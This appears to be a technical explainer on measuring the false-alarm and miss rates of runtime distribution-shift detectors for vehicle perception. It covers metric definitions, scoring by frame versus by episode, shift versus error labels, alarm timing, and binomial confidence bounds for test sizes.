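# Measuring false alarms and misses of runtime shift detectors in vehicle perception

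## What a runtime shift detector does and how it can be wrong

Automated vehicles use perception modules to identify objects, lanes, distances and free space from camera and lidar data. These modules are learned components, mostly deep neural networks. They work best on data that resemble their training examples, but often produce normal-looking output even when the data don't. A runtime shift detector is a separate component that runs alongside the perception module while the vehicle drives. It scores how different the incoming data look from the training or reference data, and raises an alarm when the score is too high.

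The detector can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, it signals a shift when conditions are normal, and the vehicle slows or stops unnecessarily. In a miss, it fails to signal a shift when conditions have changed, and the vehicle keeps using its perception module in conditions nobody prepared it for. Engineers use test drives, simulated runs and recorded data to estimate how often each error occurs. These estimates help determine whether and where the vehicle may rely on the module.

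### From camera frame to fallback

Suppose a car drives into fog. Its perception module processes a frame from the forward camera and reports two cars and no pedestrians, and the planner plots a path from that list. If the module has missed a pedestrian standing in the fog, nothing in the list shows the error. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, call such failures silent for this reason.

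Meanwhile, the shift detector reduces the same frame to a single number, the shift score, which is higher for less familiar data. It compares the score with a threshold that engineers chose before deployment, using a calibration set kept separate from the examples used to estimate error rates. If the score is above the threshold, the detector raises an alarm that triggers a fallback, such as slowing down, switching to another sensor, handing over to a person or stopping. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, stress that architecture matters as much as detection, since the rest of the system has to be able to act on the alarm in real time. Fallbacks can also interrupt normal driving. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, observe that an emergency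 brake that stops the car for every object a sensor picks up is too conservative to leave the system much availability. A detector that raises an alarm at every trace of mist has the same fault.

The score can come from several sources. The simplest is the perception module's confidence in its output, with low confidence treated as a warning. But networks are often confident when they are wrong, and an overlooked object may produce no output to score. When Yatbaz and colleagues used inverted confidence to detect overlooked objects, it did worse than chance, probably because frames with omissions tend to contain more objects and therefore have a higher top confidence score.

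Distance in feature space measures how far a new frame's features, the numbers a network computes internally, lie from those of the training data. A related method fits a probability model to the training features and scores a frame by how improbable its features are. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested this method at length in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. Reconstruction error relies on a network trained to compress and redraw normal images. The network redraws unfamiliar content badly, so the difference between the frame and its copy can serve as the score.

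A detector can also use a statistical test to check whether a window of recent frames differs from a stored reference set. The result applies to the window as a whole, not to any single frame. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested this approach on windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial images. Larger windows generally detected the shift more often, but the detector has to wait longer for them to fill.

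### What has shifted

Fog, glare and an unfamiliar street layout change how a scene looks without changing what the things in it are. Researchers call this covariate shift. In the notation that Hodge and colleagues use, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the distribution of correct labels for a given input, stays the same, so a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian. A new kind of object is a different problem. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog that crosses the road in front of a network whose training classes include no dogs. They call this "novelty" and use "semantic shift" for known objects in unusual forms, such as an overturned truck, whereas Keser and colleagues use "semantic shift" for new objects. A new city may well bring both covariate shift and new objects. The difference matters for the fallback, because cleaning up the image or switching to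 a backup sensor may rescue the perception output in fog, but a better picture of the dog won't help a network that has no label for dogs.

A detector that catches one kind of shift well can miss nearly all cases of another. Keser and colleagues tested GradNorm, which scores an image by the gradients it produces in the network. With the threshold set so that 5% of normal street images caused an alarm, GradNorm missed 6% of images with dense synthetic fog but 94% of images with synthetic objects pasted in.

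Designers must also choose what the detector should detect. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three targets that the literature tends to blur. A monitor can check whether the vehicle has left its operational design domain, meaning the stated road, weather and speed conditions in which the system is meant to work. It can check whether the data are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. Or it can try to predict whether the perception module will get a given input wrong. For example, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but may be almost absent from the training images. The module may read either sign correctly, or fail on a common one. A shift detector in the strict sense checks only whether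 the data are OOD, so a correct alarm does not prove that the perception output was wrong.

### Two errors and one threshold

Once the condition to detect is chosen, every trial falls into one of four cells. The counts below are for an invented set of 400 test drives, 100 of them in fog that the detector should flag.

| | Fog | No fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 15 (false alarms) | 95 |
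| No alarm in time | 20 (misses) | 285 | 305 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of drives without fog in which the detector alarmed (15 of 300, or 5%). The miss rate is the share of foggy drives in which it failed to alarm in time (20 of 100, or 20%). Precision is the share of alarms that were correct (80 of 95, or 84%). Of the three, precision generalizes least well from the test to real roads, because it depends on the share of test drives that had fog. If only 1 in 100 drives on real roads is foggy, the detector will raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 drives, and precision will drop to 14% even though both error rates stay the same.

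Lowering the threshold makes the detector alarm more readily, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Yatbaz and colleagues measured this tradeoff for a monitor of lidar-based object detection. Their monitor looks for overlooked road users rather than shift itself, but the tradeoff works the same way. The test data were 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and in 918 of them the perception module had overlooked at least one road user in the corridor ahead. To catch half of those 918 frames, the monitor had to alarm on 24% of the other frames. This false-alarm rate rose to 50% when the monitor caught 80% of them, 64% when it caught 90%, and 76% when it caught 95%. At that last setting, roughly 870 correct alarms come with some 3,870 false ones, a precision of about 18%, whereas alarming on every frame would already reach 15%. This is a weak monitor, and its developers present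 it as a low-cost supervisory signal that cannot assure safety by itself. A better monitor would raise fewer false alarms while catching the same share of frames, but it would still face the tradeoff. Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm, which no property of the detector can determine.

### AUROC and FPR95

Research papers seldom report the two error rates at one threshold. More often, they report a summary across thresholds, such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. The ROC curve plots the share of shifted cases caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from the top of the score range to the bottom. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

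AUROC depends only on ranking, so it cannot give the error rates at a particular threshold. When Yatbaz and colleagues let the lidar monitor use several successive frames instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.686 to 0.704. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, however, its miss rate rose on average from about 27% to 34%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 47% to 37%. The figures vary widely between training runs, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, AUROC would have been a poor guide for an engineer who needed fewer misses at that threshold.

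The other common summary is the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95. It is the share of the negative class that the detector misclassifies when the threshold is set so that it correctly classifies 95% of the positive class. Authors disagree about which class is positive, so an FPR95 value describes a specific operating point only when the positive class is known.

Two road-scene benchmarks both report a metric called FPR95, but it measures false alarms in one and misses in the other. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) scores individual pixels of street images and counts the anomaly as positive. Its FPR95 is therefore the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Keser and colleagues (2025) score whole images and count the normal class as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of shifted images that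 raise no alarm when 5% of normal images do. The best method in the 2021 benchmark's anomaly track had an FPR95 of 15%, and the best in the 2025 benchmark had 16% on photographs of road hazards. The definitions differ even though the papers share an author, Matthias Rottmann, and the later one uses images from the earlier one as test data.

The choice of positive class changes FPR95 even when the detector and the data are the same. Suppose scores on normal frames follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores on shifted frames follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. AUROC is then 0.91. FPR95 is 25% with normal as the positive class (threshold 1.64) and 61% with shifted as the positive class (threshold −0.29).

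Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund complained of this mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023). *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), in which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced the widely used detector ODIN, treats normal images as positive. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats shifted images as positive because the work it compares itself with does so. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the proportion of shifted samples taken for normal, which are misses, but then describes it as a measure of false alarms. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) report FPR95 values between 0.83 and 0.88 for six detectors, but their evaluation protocol doesn't state which class is positive. It is best to look for the definition before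 using an FPR95 value, and to discard the value if there is none.

Even a well-defined FPR95 may not apply to the vehicle. If the shifted class is positive, the evaluator sets the threshold from the shifted test data, so it changes with each test set. A vehicle has one threshold, which its makers must choose without knowing which shift will occur. If the normal class is positive, the threshold doesn't depend on the shifted data, but it is set for a 5% false-alarm rate, which the designers may not want.

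A miss rate applies only to a particular detector, threshold and kind of shift. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues showed this in 2023 with ODIN, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They fixed the threshold so that 5% of normal images caused an alarm. ODIN then missed 4% of the images in one shifted dataset, 11% in another and 51% in a third. The order of difficulty also depends on the detector. Under the same rule, a second detector missed 14% of the images in the dataset where ODIN missed 4%, and 5% in the one where ODIN missed 51%. These were toy images, but the driving results of Keser and colleagues have the same pattern. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.94 both on real road hazards and on synthetic inserted objects, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it missed 23% of the real hazards and 53% of the synthetic objects.

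Some errors don't show up in either AUROC or FPR95. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, includes cases where a detector separates normal from anomalous scores well, but its score is slow to cross the deployed threshold. In a vehicle, an alarm that comes after the collision is a miss, even if the AUROC is high. In object detection, *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that neither metric counts unknown objects that the system ignores entirely.

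Deciding whether to rely on a perception module requires knowing the shift detector's false-alarm rate and miss rate at one threshold, fixed in advance. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing safety requirements in that form, as a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector". To estimate these rates, engineers must first decide whether a frame, an episode or an accident counts as one trial. They must also work out how many tests they need for a confidence bound tight enough to use, and what the resulting rates would permit the vehicle to do.

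## What counts as one test and what counts as an error

An error rate is meaningful only once the evaluator has chosen what counts as one trial and which condition the alarm should track. For the same detector, threshold and test drives, the results in *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) yield a miss rate of 4% if a whole simulated run is one trial and 89% if each frame is. The condition to track could be any shift in the data, a wrong perception output or a coming accident, and an alarm that is correct under one of these definitions may be false under another.

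### Frames, objects and episodes

Cheng and colleagues ran Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in the CARLA driving simulator. In their highway test, other vehicles cut in front of the car or brake suddenly, and 25 of the 75 test runs end in a collision. One detector they tried, which is close to a shift detector, trains on collision-free driving and scores the messages that Apollo's modules exchange by their reconstruction error. They also built a monitor, EvoEye, which learns from runs with and without collisions to predict a crash within the next 3 seconds. For each detector, they picked a threshold on separate validation runs, aiming for false alarms on 5% of safe frames.

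In scoring by frame, a frame counted as unsafe if a collision followed within 3 seconds. In scoring by run, a run counted as unsafe if it ended in a collision, and an alarm on any frame of the run counted as a detection. The false-alarm figures below are calculated from the published precision and recall (recall is the share of unsafe cases detected, which equals 1 minus the miss rate). The EvoEye figures are for its initial version, before extra rounds of training.

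| | Scored by frame | Scored by run |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, misses | 89% of 1,242 unsafe frames | 1 of 25 collision runs (4%) |
| Reconstruction error, false alarms | about 7% of 31,304 safe frames | 50 of 50 safe runs (100%) |
| EvoEye, misses | 51% of 1,242 unsafe frames | 0 of 25 collision runs |
| EvoEye, false alarms | about 7% of 31,304 safe frames | 42 of 50 safe runs (84%) |

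An average run has 434 frames and lasts about 22 seconds, so even a rare false alarm has many chances to occur. A detector that alarmed at random on 1% of frames would alarm at least once in 99% of these runs if the frames were independent, although real alarms cluster because neighbouring frames are nearly alike. Having many frames also lowers the miss rate, because one alarmed frame is enough for a detection. The reconstruction-error detector can therefore miss nine in ten unsafe frames and still be counted as detecting almost every collision.

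When Cheng and colleagues set a stricter threshold, aiming for false alarms on 1% of safe frames, EvoEye alarmed on just under 2% of them. These false alarms still occurred in 30 of the 50 safe runs, and EvoEye now missed 4 of the 25 collisions. Counting only alarms that lasted three frames in a row reduced the number of safe runs with false alarms to 19 but raised the number of missed collisions to 9.

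Objects can also serve as trials. Suppose a perception module overlooks ten pedestrians. Nine are in view for 10 frames each, and the tenth, who is waiting at a crossing, is in view for 210. A detector that alarms only for the pedestrian at the crossing misses 30% of the frames with an overlooked pedestrian, but 90% of the overlooked pedestrians. Counting by frame gives the most weight to whatever stays in view longest, which may not be what the car is about to hit. The lidar results of Yatbaz and colleagues are weighted this way too, because they count frames with at least one overlooked road user, and a frame with three counts the same as a frame with one.

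The episode is usually the right unit for deciding whether to rely on a perception module. A car that stops on the first alarm stops once per episode, however many frames the alarm lasts, and a crash also happens once. Frame counts are still useful for tuning a threshold because they make better use of scarce data. Reports of a false-alarm rate per episode should always include the episode length, since a detector has far more chances to raise a false alarm in a ten-minute drive than in a 22-second run.

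### Shift labels and error labels

A shift label records whether the data have shifted, and an error label records whether the perception output is wrong. An alarm in light mist when the module has detected every pedestrian is correct under the shift label but false under the error label. If the detector raises no alarm on a clear day while the module fails to detect a cyclist, that is correct under the shift label but a miss under the error label.

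Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge detectors by how well they discard wrong predictions, not by how well they spot out-of-distribution (OOD) data. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the correct answer. An ideal monitor raises an alarm for every input outside this set and for none inside it. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection and regard OOD detection as a proxy for it. The proxy depends on the assumption that a network performs well on inputs that resemble its training data and poorly on the rest.

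They object partly because "unusual" has no exact boundary. When they brightened test photographs in steps, the network's accuracy had dropped by about 13% at one step, but it still got more than 80% of the images right. Whether those images are OOD is a judgment call. Even with a sharp boundary, the proxy would still produce both kinds of error, as with the mist and the cyclist. It would raise needless alarms, which reduce availability, and miss the network's mistakes on ordinary inputs.

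To measure the gap, Guérin and colleagues took three datasets of small images and paired each with nine shifted sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained images that were brighter, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. With two networks, this gave 54 test cases. They simulated a perfect shift detector by using the known shift labels, then counted how many of the network's errors it would catch.

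Even on new classes, where every prediction is wrong by definition, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the 18 tests, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed more on altered images and attacks, where many of its alarms were also for correct predictions.

The study also compared six real detectors in pairs across all 54 cases, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one was consistently ahead of the other. The ranking depended on the label. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of prediction errors, but had no such lead at catching shifted images. Someone who chose a detector from published OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. The label also matters when building a detector. When a simple version of Outside-the-Box was built without the training images that the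 network got wrong, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at 68%.

These were toy images, and the size of the gap depends on what share of the test images are shifted. A hypothetical perception module might be wrong on 5% of normal frames and 40% of shifted ones. If half of the test frames are shifted, a perfect shift detector catches 89% of the module's errors. If only 1% of frames on real roads are shifted, it catches 7%, because nearly all the errors occur on normal frames. The case against shift labels is therefore stronger for driving than the published percentages suggest, at least where errors on normal frames are common.

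The first argument for shift labels is that test fleets can get them more easily than error labels. The log already gives the time and place of a recording, but to learn whether the perception module overlooked a pedestrian, someone has to annotate the recording or check it against a better sensor. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared road-test logs from different weeks and regions without annotating what the perception output should have been. Guérin and colleagues say that measuring performance on errors is easy, since research datasets come with correct answers and one only has to run the network, but test fleets rarely have those answers.

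Shift labels also remain valid when the network is retrained, because they describe the recording conditions, such as fog. Error labels change with every software update because a retrained network has a different scope, and recomputing them requires correct answers for every frame. They also count a correct output in unfamiliar conditions as a success, even though it may be luck.

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, offers a definition between the two positions, using the example of a network that estimates where an aircraft is on a runway. An input counts as in-distribution if a correct answer exists, the network's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and networks retrained with other random seeds or designs give nearly the same answer. The label therefore depends on whether the output can be relied on, and an input doesn't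 qualify just because one network happens to get it right. The definition's weakness, which Valentin discusses at length, is that similar networks can agree on a wrong answer.

Even under this definition, the two error rates require different data. Valentin proposes counting false rejections on the ordinary training and validation data and inspecting the rejected samples by hand. Counting misses requires a labelled set of shifted inputs that the developers do not use to tune the detector.

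When the correct perception outputs are known, as in simulation or on annotated recordings, evaluators have little reason to report only one version of the error rates. If only shift labels exist, the miss rate describes how well the detector recognises fog or a new city, and the evaluator must measure separately how often the perception module fails in those conditions.

### A detectable shift with little effect

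A study by Lu and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company Didi, offers evidence on how far shift and performance can diverge on real roads. They examined about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, of another vehicle cutting in. They kept the driving software the same within each comparison, so any difference should come mainly from what the cars encountered.

They first compressed each recording into 64 numbers, then trained a classifier to predict which of two periods a recording came from. If the periods are alike, the classifier can't beat 50% accuracy. If its true accuracy is a, then 2(a − ½) is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the periods, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. Between weeks in the same region, accuracy averaged 53.4%, so the distance was at least 0.068. This means some event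 was at least about 7 percentage points more likely in one week than in the other. Between regions, accuracy was 66.5% and the distance was at least 0.33.

The data did shift between weeks, and the researchers could trace parts of the shift to U-turns on the test route, cut-ins by large vehicles and temporary roadworks. But the share of recordings with an uncomfortable driving event barely changed, from 6.24% in one period to 6.08% in the other. A detector that flagged the new week would have correctly detected the shift, but its alarm would have been almost useless as a warning about comfort.

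Didi computes discomfort from the motion of the car and the vehicles around it. It is not a perception error, and some other measure may have changed more. In a broader set of driving scenes, the event rate went from 1.10% on one day to 1.18% two days later, so performance drifts somewhat. Still, the comparison shows why "any shift" is a poor condition for an alarm to track. With around 20,000 test recordings, a classifier accuracy of 51% is distinguishable from chance, so given enough data, almost any two weeks of driving would probably count as shifted.

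### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), from the same group that argued for error labels, proposes scoring a detector by its effect on the vehicle. It compares a vehicle that uses the perception module alone, the same vehicle with a detector added, and a hypothetical one with perfect perception. For each input x, the safety return S(x) is the sum of safety scores over the rest of the episode, and the mission return M(x) is the sum of scores for making progress on the trip. Below, the subscript 0 stands for the module alone, 1 for the module with the detector, and 2 for perfect perception.

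| Metric | Average over n test inputs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | SG = (1/n) Σ [S₁(xᵢ) − S₀(xᵢ)] | hazard that the detector removes |
| Residual hazard | RH = (1/n) Σ [S₂(xᵢ) − S₁(xᵢ)] | hazard that remains with the detector in place |
| Availability cost | AC = (1/n) Σ [M₀(xᵢ) − M₁(xᵢ)] | useful operation lost because the detector intervenes |

The exact definitions are integrals over the operational design domain, weighted by how likely each input is. The averages estimate these integrals only if the test data represent that domain, which Guerin and colleagues say would need strong justification in practice. Adding the first two rows cancels S₁ and leaves the average of S₂ − S₀, the hazard of the module without any detector, so a detector affects only how much of this total is removed and how much remains.

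Recall, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate can be calculated from safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost if each trial's returns are scored 0 or 1. The safety return is 0 if the perception output is wrong and the detector raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the output is correct and the detector raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. Safety gain is then the share of all trials with a wrong output and an alarm, residual hazard is the share with a wrong output and no alarm, and availability cost is the share with a correct output and an alarm. Dividing safety gain by the share of wrong outputs gives recall, and dividing residual hazard by that same share gives the miss rate. Dividing availability cost by the share of correct outputs gives the false-alarm rate.

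The reduction also works for shift labels. For the 400 invented test drives in the earlier table, safety gain is 80/400 = 0.20, residual hazard is 20/400 = 0.05 and availability cost is 15/400 = 0.0375. Dividing the first two by the share of drives with fog (0.25) gives the recall of 80% and the miss rate of 20%, and dividing availability cost by the share without fog (0.75) gives the false-alarm rate of 5%.

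Guerin and colleagues tested two detectors on small photographs, some with altered brightness, and scored them against the errors of an image classifier. The detector that used the classifier's own internal features had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the classifier's error rate, 32.5%. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate, and the availability cost by the share of correct predictions, shows that the detector alarmed on 23% of the wrong predictions and 23% of the correct ones, so its alarms carried no information about errors. The other detector used features from a separate network trained to reconstruct images. It alarmed on 57% of the wrong predictions and 45% of the correct ones, which is only slightly better than chance.

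The binary version treats every miss as equally harmful and every false alarm as a loss of availability only, which is wrong in traffic. Reading a "speed limit 30" sign as 20 is less serious than reading a stop sign as a speed limit, and overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement is less serious than overlooking one in the lane. False alarms can also be dangerous. In a test on emergency landings by drones, Guerin and colleagues found that a detector could reduce safety by rejecting a good landing site when no other was available. Unlike the binary formulas, the general ones can represent this as a negative contribution to safety gain.

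### One pedestrian test, scored twice

Their driving experiment shows how much the choice of returns matters. A simulated car in CARLA drives along a city street, and after a few seconds a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A YOLOv5 neural network detects pedestrians in the camera image, and the car brakes if the network places one inside a fixed danger zone ahead.

The detector under test has two parts, and an alarm from either one stops the car. One part alarms when image contrast falls below a threshold, as it might in fog or with a blurred lens. The other checks that pedestrian bounding boxes are consistent from frame to frame, since a box that appears suddenly may be a ghost detection.

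Guerin and colleagues ran the scene 53 times, for 220 frames each. They disturbed the images in twelve ways, including smoke, rain, sun flare, noise and missing blocks of pixels, and applied most of these at several strengths. They then scored the same detector both per frame and per accident.

| | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by frame (pedestrian network wrong or right) | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
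| Scored by accident and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In the frame scoring, a trial is an error if the network draws a box where there is no object or leaves out an object. The network made such an error in about 25% of the frames (0.187 + 0.060). The detector alarmed on 76% of those frames and on about 9% of the others. By this scoring, the detector is useful and its false-alarm rate is tolerable.

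In the accident scoring, the safety return is negative if a collision occurs later in the run, and the mission return depends on whether the car is still moving. Without the detector, accidents occurred in 15% of the runs, or about 8 of the 53. The detector prevented half of them but reduced driving time by 80%, or about 176 of the 220 frames in an average run.

The gap comes mostly from the rule that braking ends the run. One false alarm in an early frame affects only that frame in the frame scoring, but all the remaining frames in the accident scoring. The rule also makes the count of prevented accidents somewhat less reliable, because a car that stops for no reason long before the pedestrian appears won't hit anyone, and the totals don't separate such cases from timely warnings. In the other four or so accident runs, the detector must have raised no alarm before the collision, since any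 alarm would have stopped the car.

The simulated car stops instantly, from one frame to the next, so an alarm just before impact counts as preventing an accident even when real brakes couldn't stop the car in time. A real car could also slow down and carry on once the alarm cleared, which would make the availability cost lower than 0.8. Eight accidents are too few for a reliable estimate of the share that the detector prevents. The experiment does show that a detector can score well on individual frames while the car hardly drives, but it doesn't establish what the availability cost would be on a road.

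### When an alarm counts

Accident scoring also needs a rule for how close to a collision a frame must be to count as unsafe. Cheng and colleagues label a frame as unsafe if the collision comes more than 0 and at most 3 seconds later. They chose 3 seconds because earlier studies considered the last 0.5 to 3 seconds before impact useful for preventive action. They don't apply this window when scoring whole runs, where an alarm counts whenever it occurs.

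Counting by collision instead of by frame can make a useless alarm look like a success. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-driving rules that Cheng and colleagues used as a baseline, "detected" 3 of the 25 collisions in the highway test. But it alarmed only on frames outside the 3-second window, so it had no correct detections when counted by frame. Cheng and colleagues point out this inflation themselves, though it also affects EvoEye. EvoEye's median warning time in the same test was 4.2 seconds, so at least half of its warnings began on frames that still counted as safe. A fixed window cannot show whether the danger was already building up, so those warnings could be early detections or lucky false alarms.

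The near end of the window matters more for safety, because the vehicle needs time to act. A car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop, which it would cover in 1.7 seconds without braking. If the alarm comes 1.1 seconds before the car reaches a stationary obstacle, 31 metres are left, and the car hits the obstacle at about 60 km/h even if the brakes respond at once. At 50 km/h the same alarm is early enough, provided the brakes respond within about 0.2 seconds. Handing over to a person takes longer than braking, so the deadline depends on the fallback as well as the speed. An alarm after the deadline counts as a miss because it comes too late to avoid the crash, though it may make the crash less severe.

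With shift labels, the evaluator measures delay from when the condition begins, such as when the car enters a fog bank, and the deadline is how long the vehicle can safely keep using the perception output. A detector that tests windows of 64 frames at 20 frames per second takes 3.2 seconds to fill a window with fog frames, and a car at 100 km/h covers 89 metres in that time. The detector may well raise an alarm before the window is full, but the evaluator has to measure the actual delay. Fog that thickens gradually has no natural starting point, so the test plan has to define one, such as when visibility drops below a stated distance.

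Evaluators should set the earliest and latest acceptable alarm times before the test, because the miss rate can depend heavily on them. Cheng and colleagues also tested a simple monitor that alarms when the estimated time to collision is short. At a busy intersection, it alarmed in all 99 runs that ended in a crash, so its miss rate was zero. It also alarmed in all 33 runs that didn't end in a crash. Its median warning time was 1.1 seconds. If the fallback needed 1.5 seconds to prevent a collision, at least half of the 99 detections would count as misses.

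## How many test episodes a confidence bound needs

The crash monitor EvoEye missed none of the 25 collision runs in its highway test. A monitor that misses one collision in twenty would have a 28% chance of missing none in 25 runs. An upper confidence bound on the miss rate accounts for this chance. EvoEye's bound is 11%, so a true miss rate of one in ten is still plausible.

The usual calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and come from one stable set of conditions. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, which compares robot controllers, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) likewise assume that each trial starts from a fresh random draw of the test conditions. The calculation also assumes that engineers fixed the threshold before the test, because a threshold tuned on the test episodes makes the detector look better than it is.

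### The exact upper bound

Suppose the detector has the same probability p of missing each shifted episode. In n independent episodes, the number of misses X then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n episodes contain the misses. If x misses occur in the test, the exact 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

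P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing from k = 0 to k = x.

At any higher miss rate, a count of x or lower would occur in fewer than 5% of tests. Clopper and Pearson introduced the method in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. The method works the same way for false alarms, with X as the number of normal episodes in which the detector alarms.

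The bound falls below the true miss rate only when the test produces an unusually low count of misses, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. If engineers repeated the whole test many times, the bound would therefore cover the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions. The 95% is a property of the procedure, not the probability that this particular detector's miss rate lies below the bound.

Software often returns a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A safety requirement usually concerns only the upper end, so the full 5% can be allotted to it. With no misses in 59 episodes, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 4.95%, while the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 6.1%. To get the one-sided 95% bound from such software, request a two-sided 90% interval and use its upper end.

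### No errors, and the rule of three

When the test produces no misses, only the k = 0 term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The bound is then

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. With no errors in 300 episodes, the upper bound is about 1%. For EvoEye's 25 runs, the rule gives 12%, slightly above the exact 11.3%.

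Solving the equation for the number of episodes gives the test size needed. The table lists the smallest number of episodes that keeps the exact 95% upper bound at or below the target.

| Target upper bound | No errors | 1 error | 2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A target five times stricter requires about five times as many episodes. A single error raises the requirement by almost 60%. For small targets, the number of episodes needed is roughly 3.0 divided by the target with no errors, 4.7 divided by the target with one error, and 6.3 divided by the target with two.

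Perfect results from a handful of runs are weak evidence by this standard. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a monitor that checks a vehicle's perception system for faults. The monitor raised no false alarms in 10 runs of one accident scenario, which varied the time of day and the weather. If the runs count as independent trials, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 26%. Because all ten runs repeat the same scenario, they also provide little evidence about false alarms in other scenarios.

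Repeating drives under the same conditions can also reduce the number of independent trials in a larger test. Suppose a team drives six times on each of ten foggy mornings and records no misses. If all 60 drives were independent, the bound would be 4.9%. But if the fog stays the same all morning, the detector may catch it on all six drives or on none. The test then has only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%. The correct bound probably lies between these two figures. Spreading the drives over more mornings is safer than correcting the result afterwards. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated clustered test data and found that a standard correction for clustering still gave the wrong coverage when there were few data.

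### Shifted and normal episodes

The n in these formulas is the number of shifted episodes for misses and the number of normal episodes for false alarms. In the invented set of test drives, 20 misses in 100 foggy drives give an upper bound of 27.7% on the miss rate, and 15 false alarms in the 300 other drives give an upper bound of 7.6% on the false alarm rate.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) evaluates a shift detector for an emergency braking system in CARLA, where the shift is rain heavier than any in the training images. The test has 200 simulated episodes, 108 normal and 92 with shifted inputs. Even if the detector made no errors, the upper bounds would be 3.2% for misses, based on the 92 shifted episodes, and 2.7% for false alarms, based on the 108 normal ones. Using all 200 episodes for both bounds would wrongly give 1.5%.

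A paper's definition of its rates can also lead to the wrong denominator. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017) describes neural networks trained to predict whether a simulated control system will reach an unsafe state. It defines the false-negative rate as the number of misses divided by all test cases, including safe ones. Five networks voting together had no misses in 10,000 test cases for a pendulum on a cart, and the paper reports a 99% interval of 0 to 0.067% for the false-negative rate. But only 1,250 of those cases were unsafe. With 1,250 as the denominator, the same method gives an upper limit of 0.53%, about eight times as high.

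Shifted episodes are usually harder to collect than normal ones. If 1 in 100 ordinary drives is foggy, a fleet needs about 5,900 drives to collect 59 foggy ones. The other 5,800 or so are far more than it needs for a 1% bound on false alarms. A team that wants a tight bound on misses therefore has to seek out fog, create it on a test track or simulate it.

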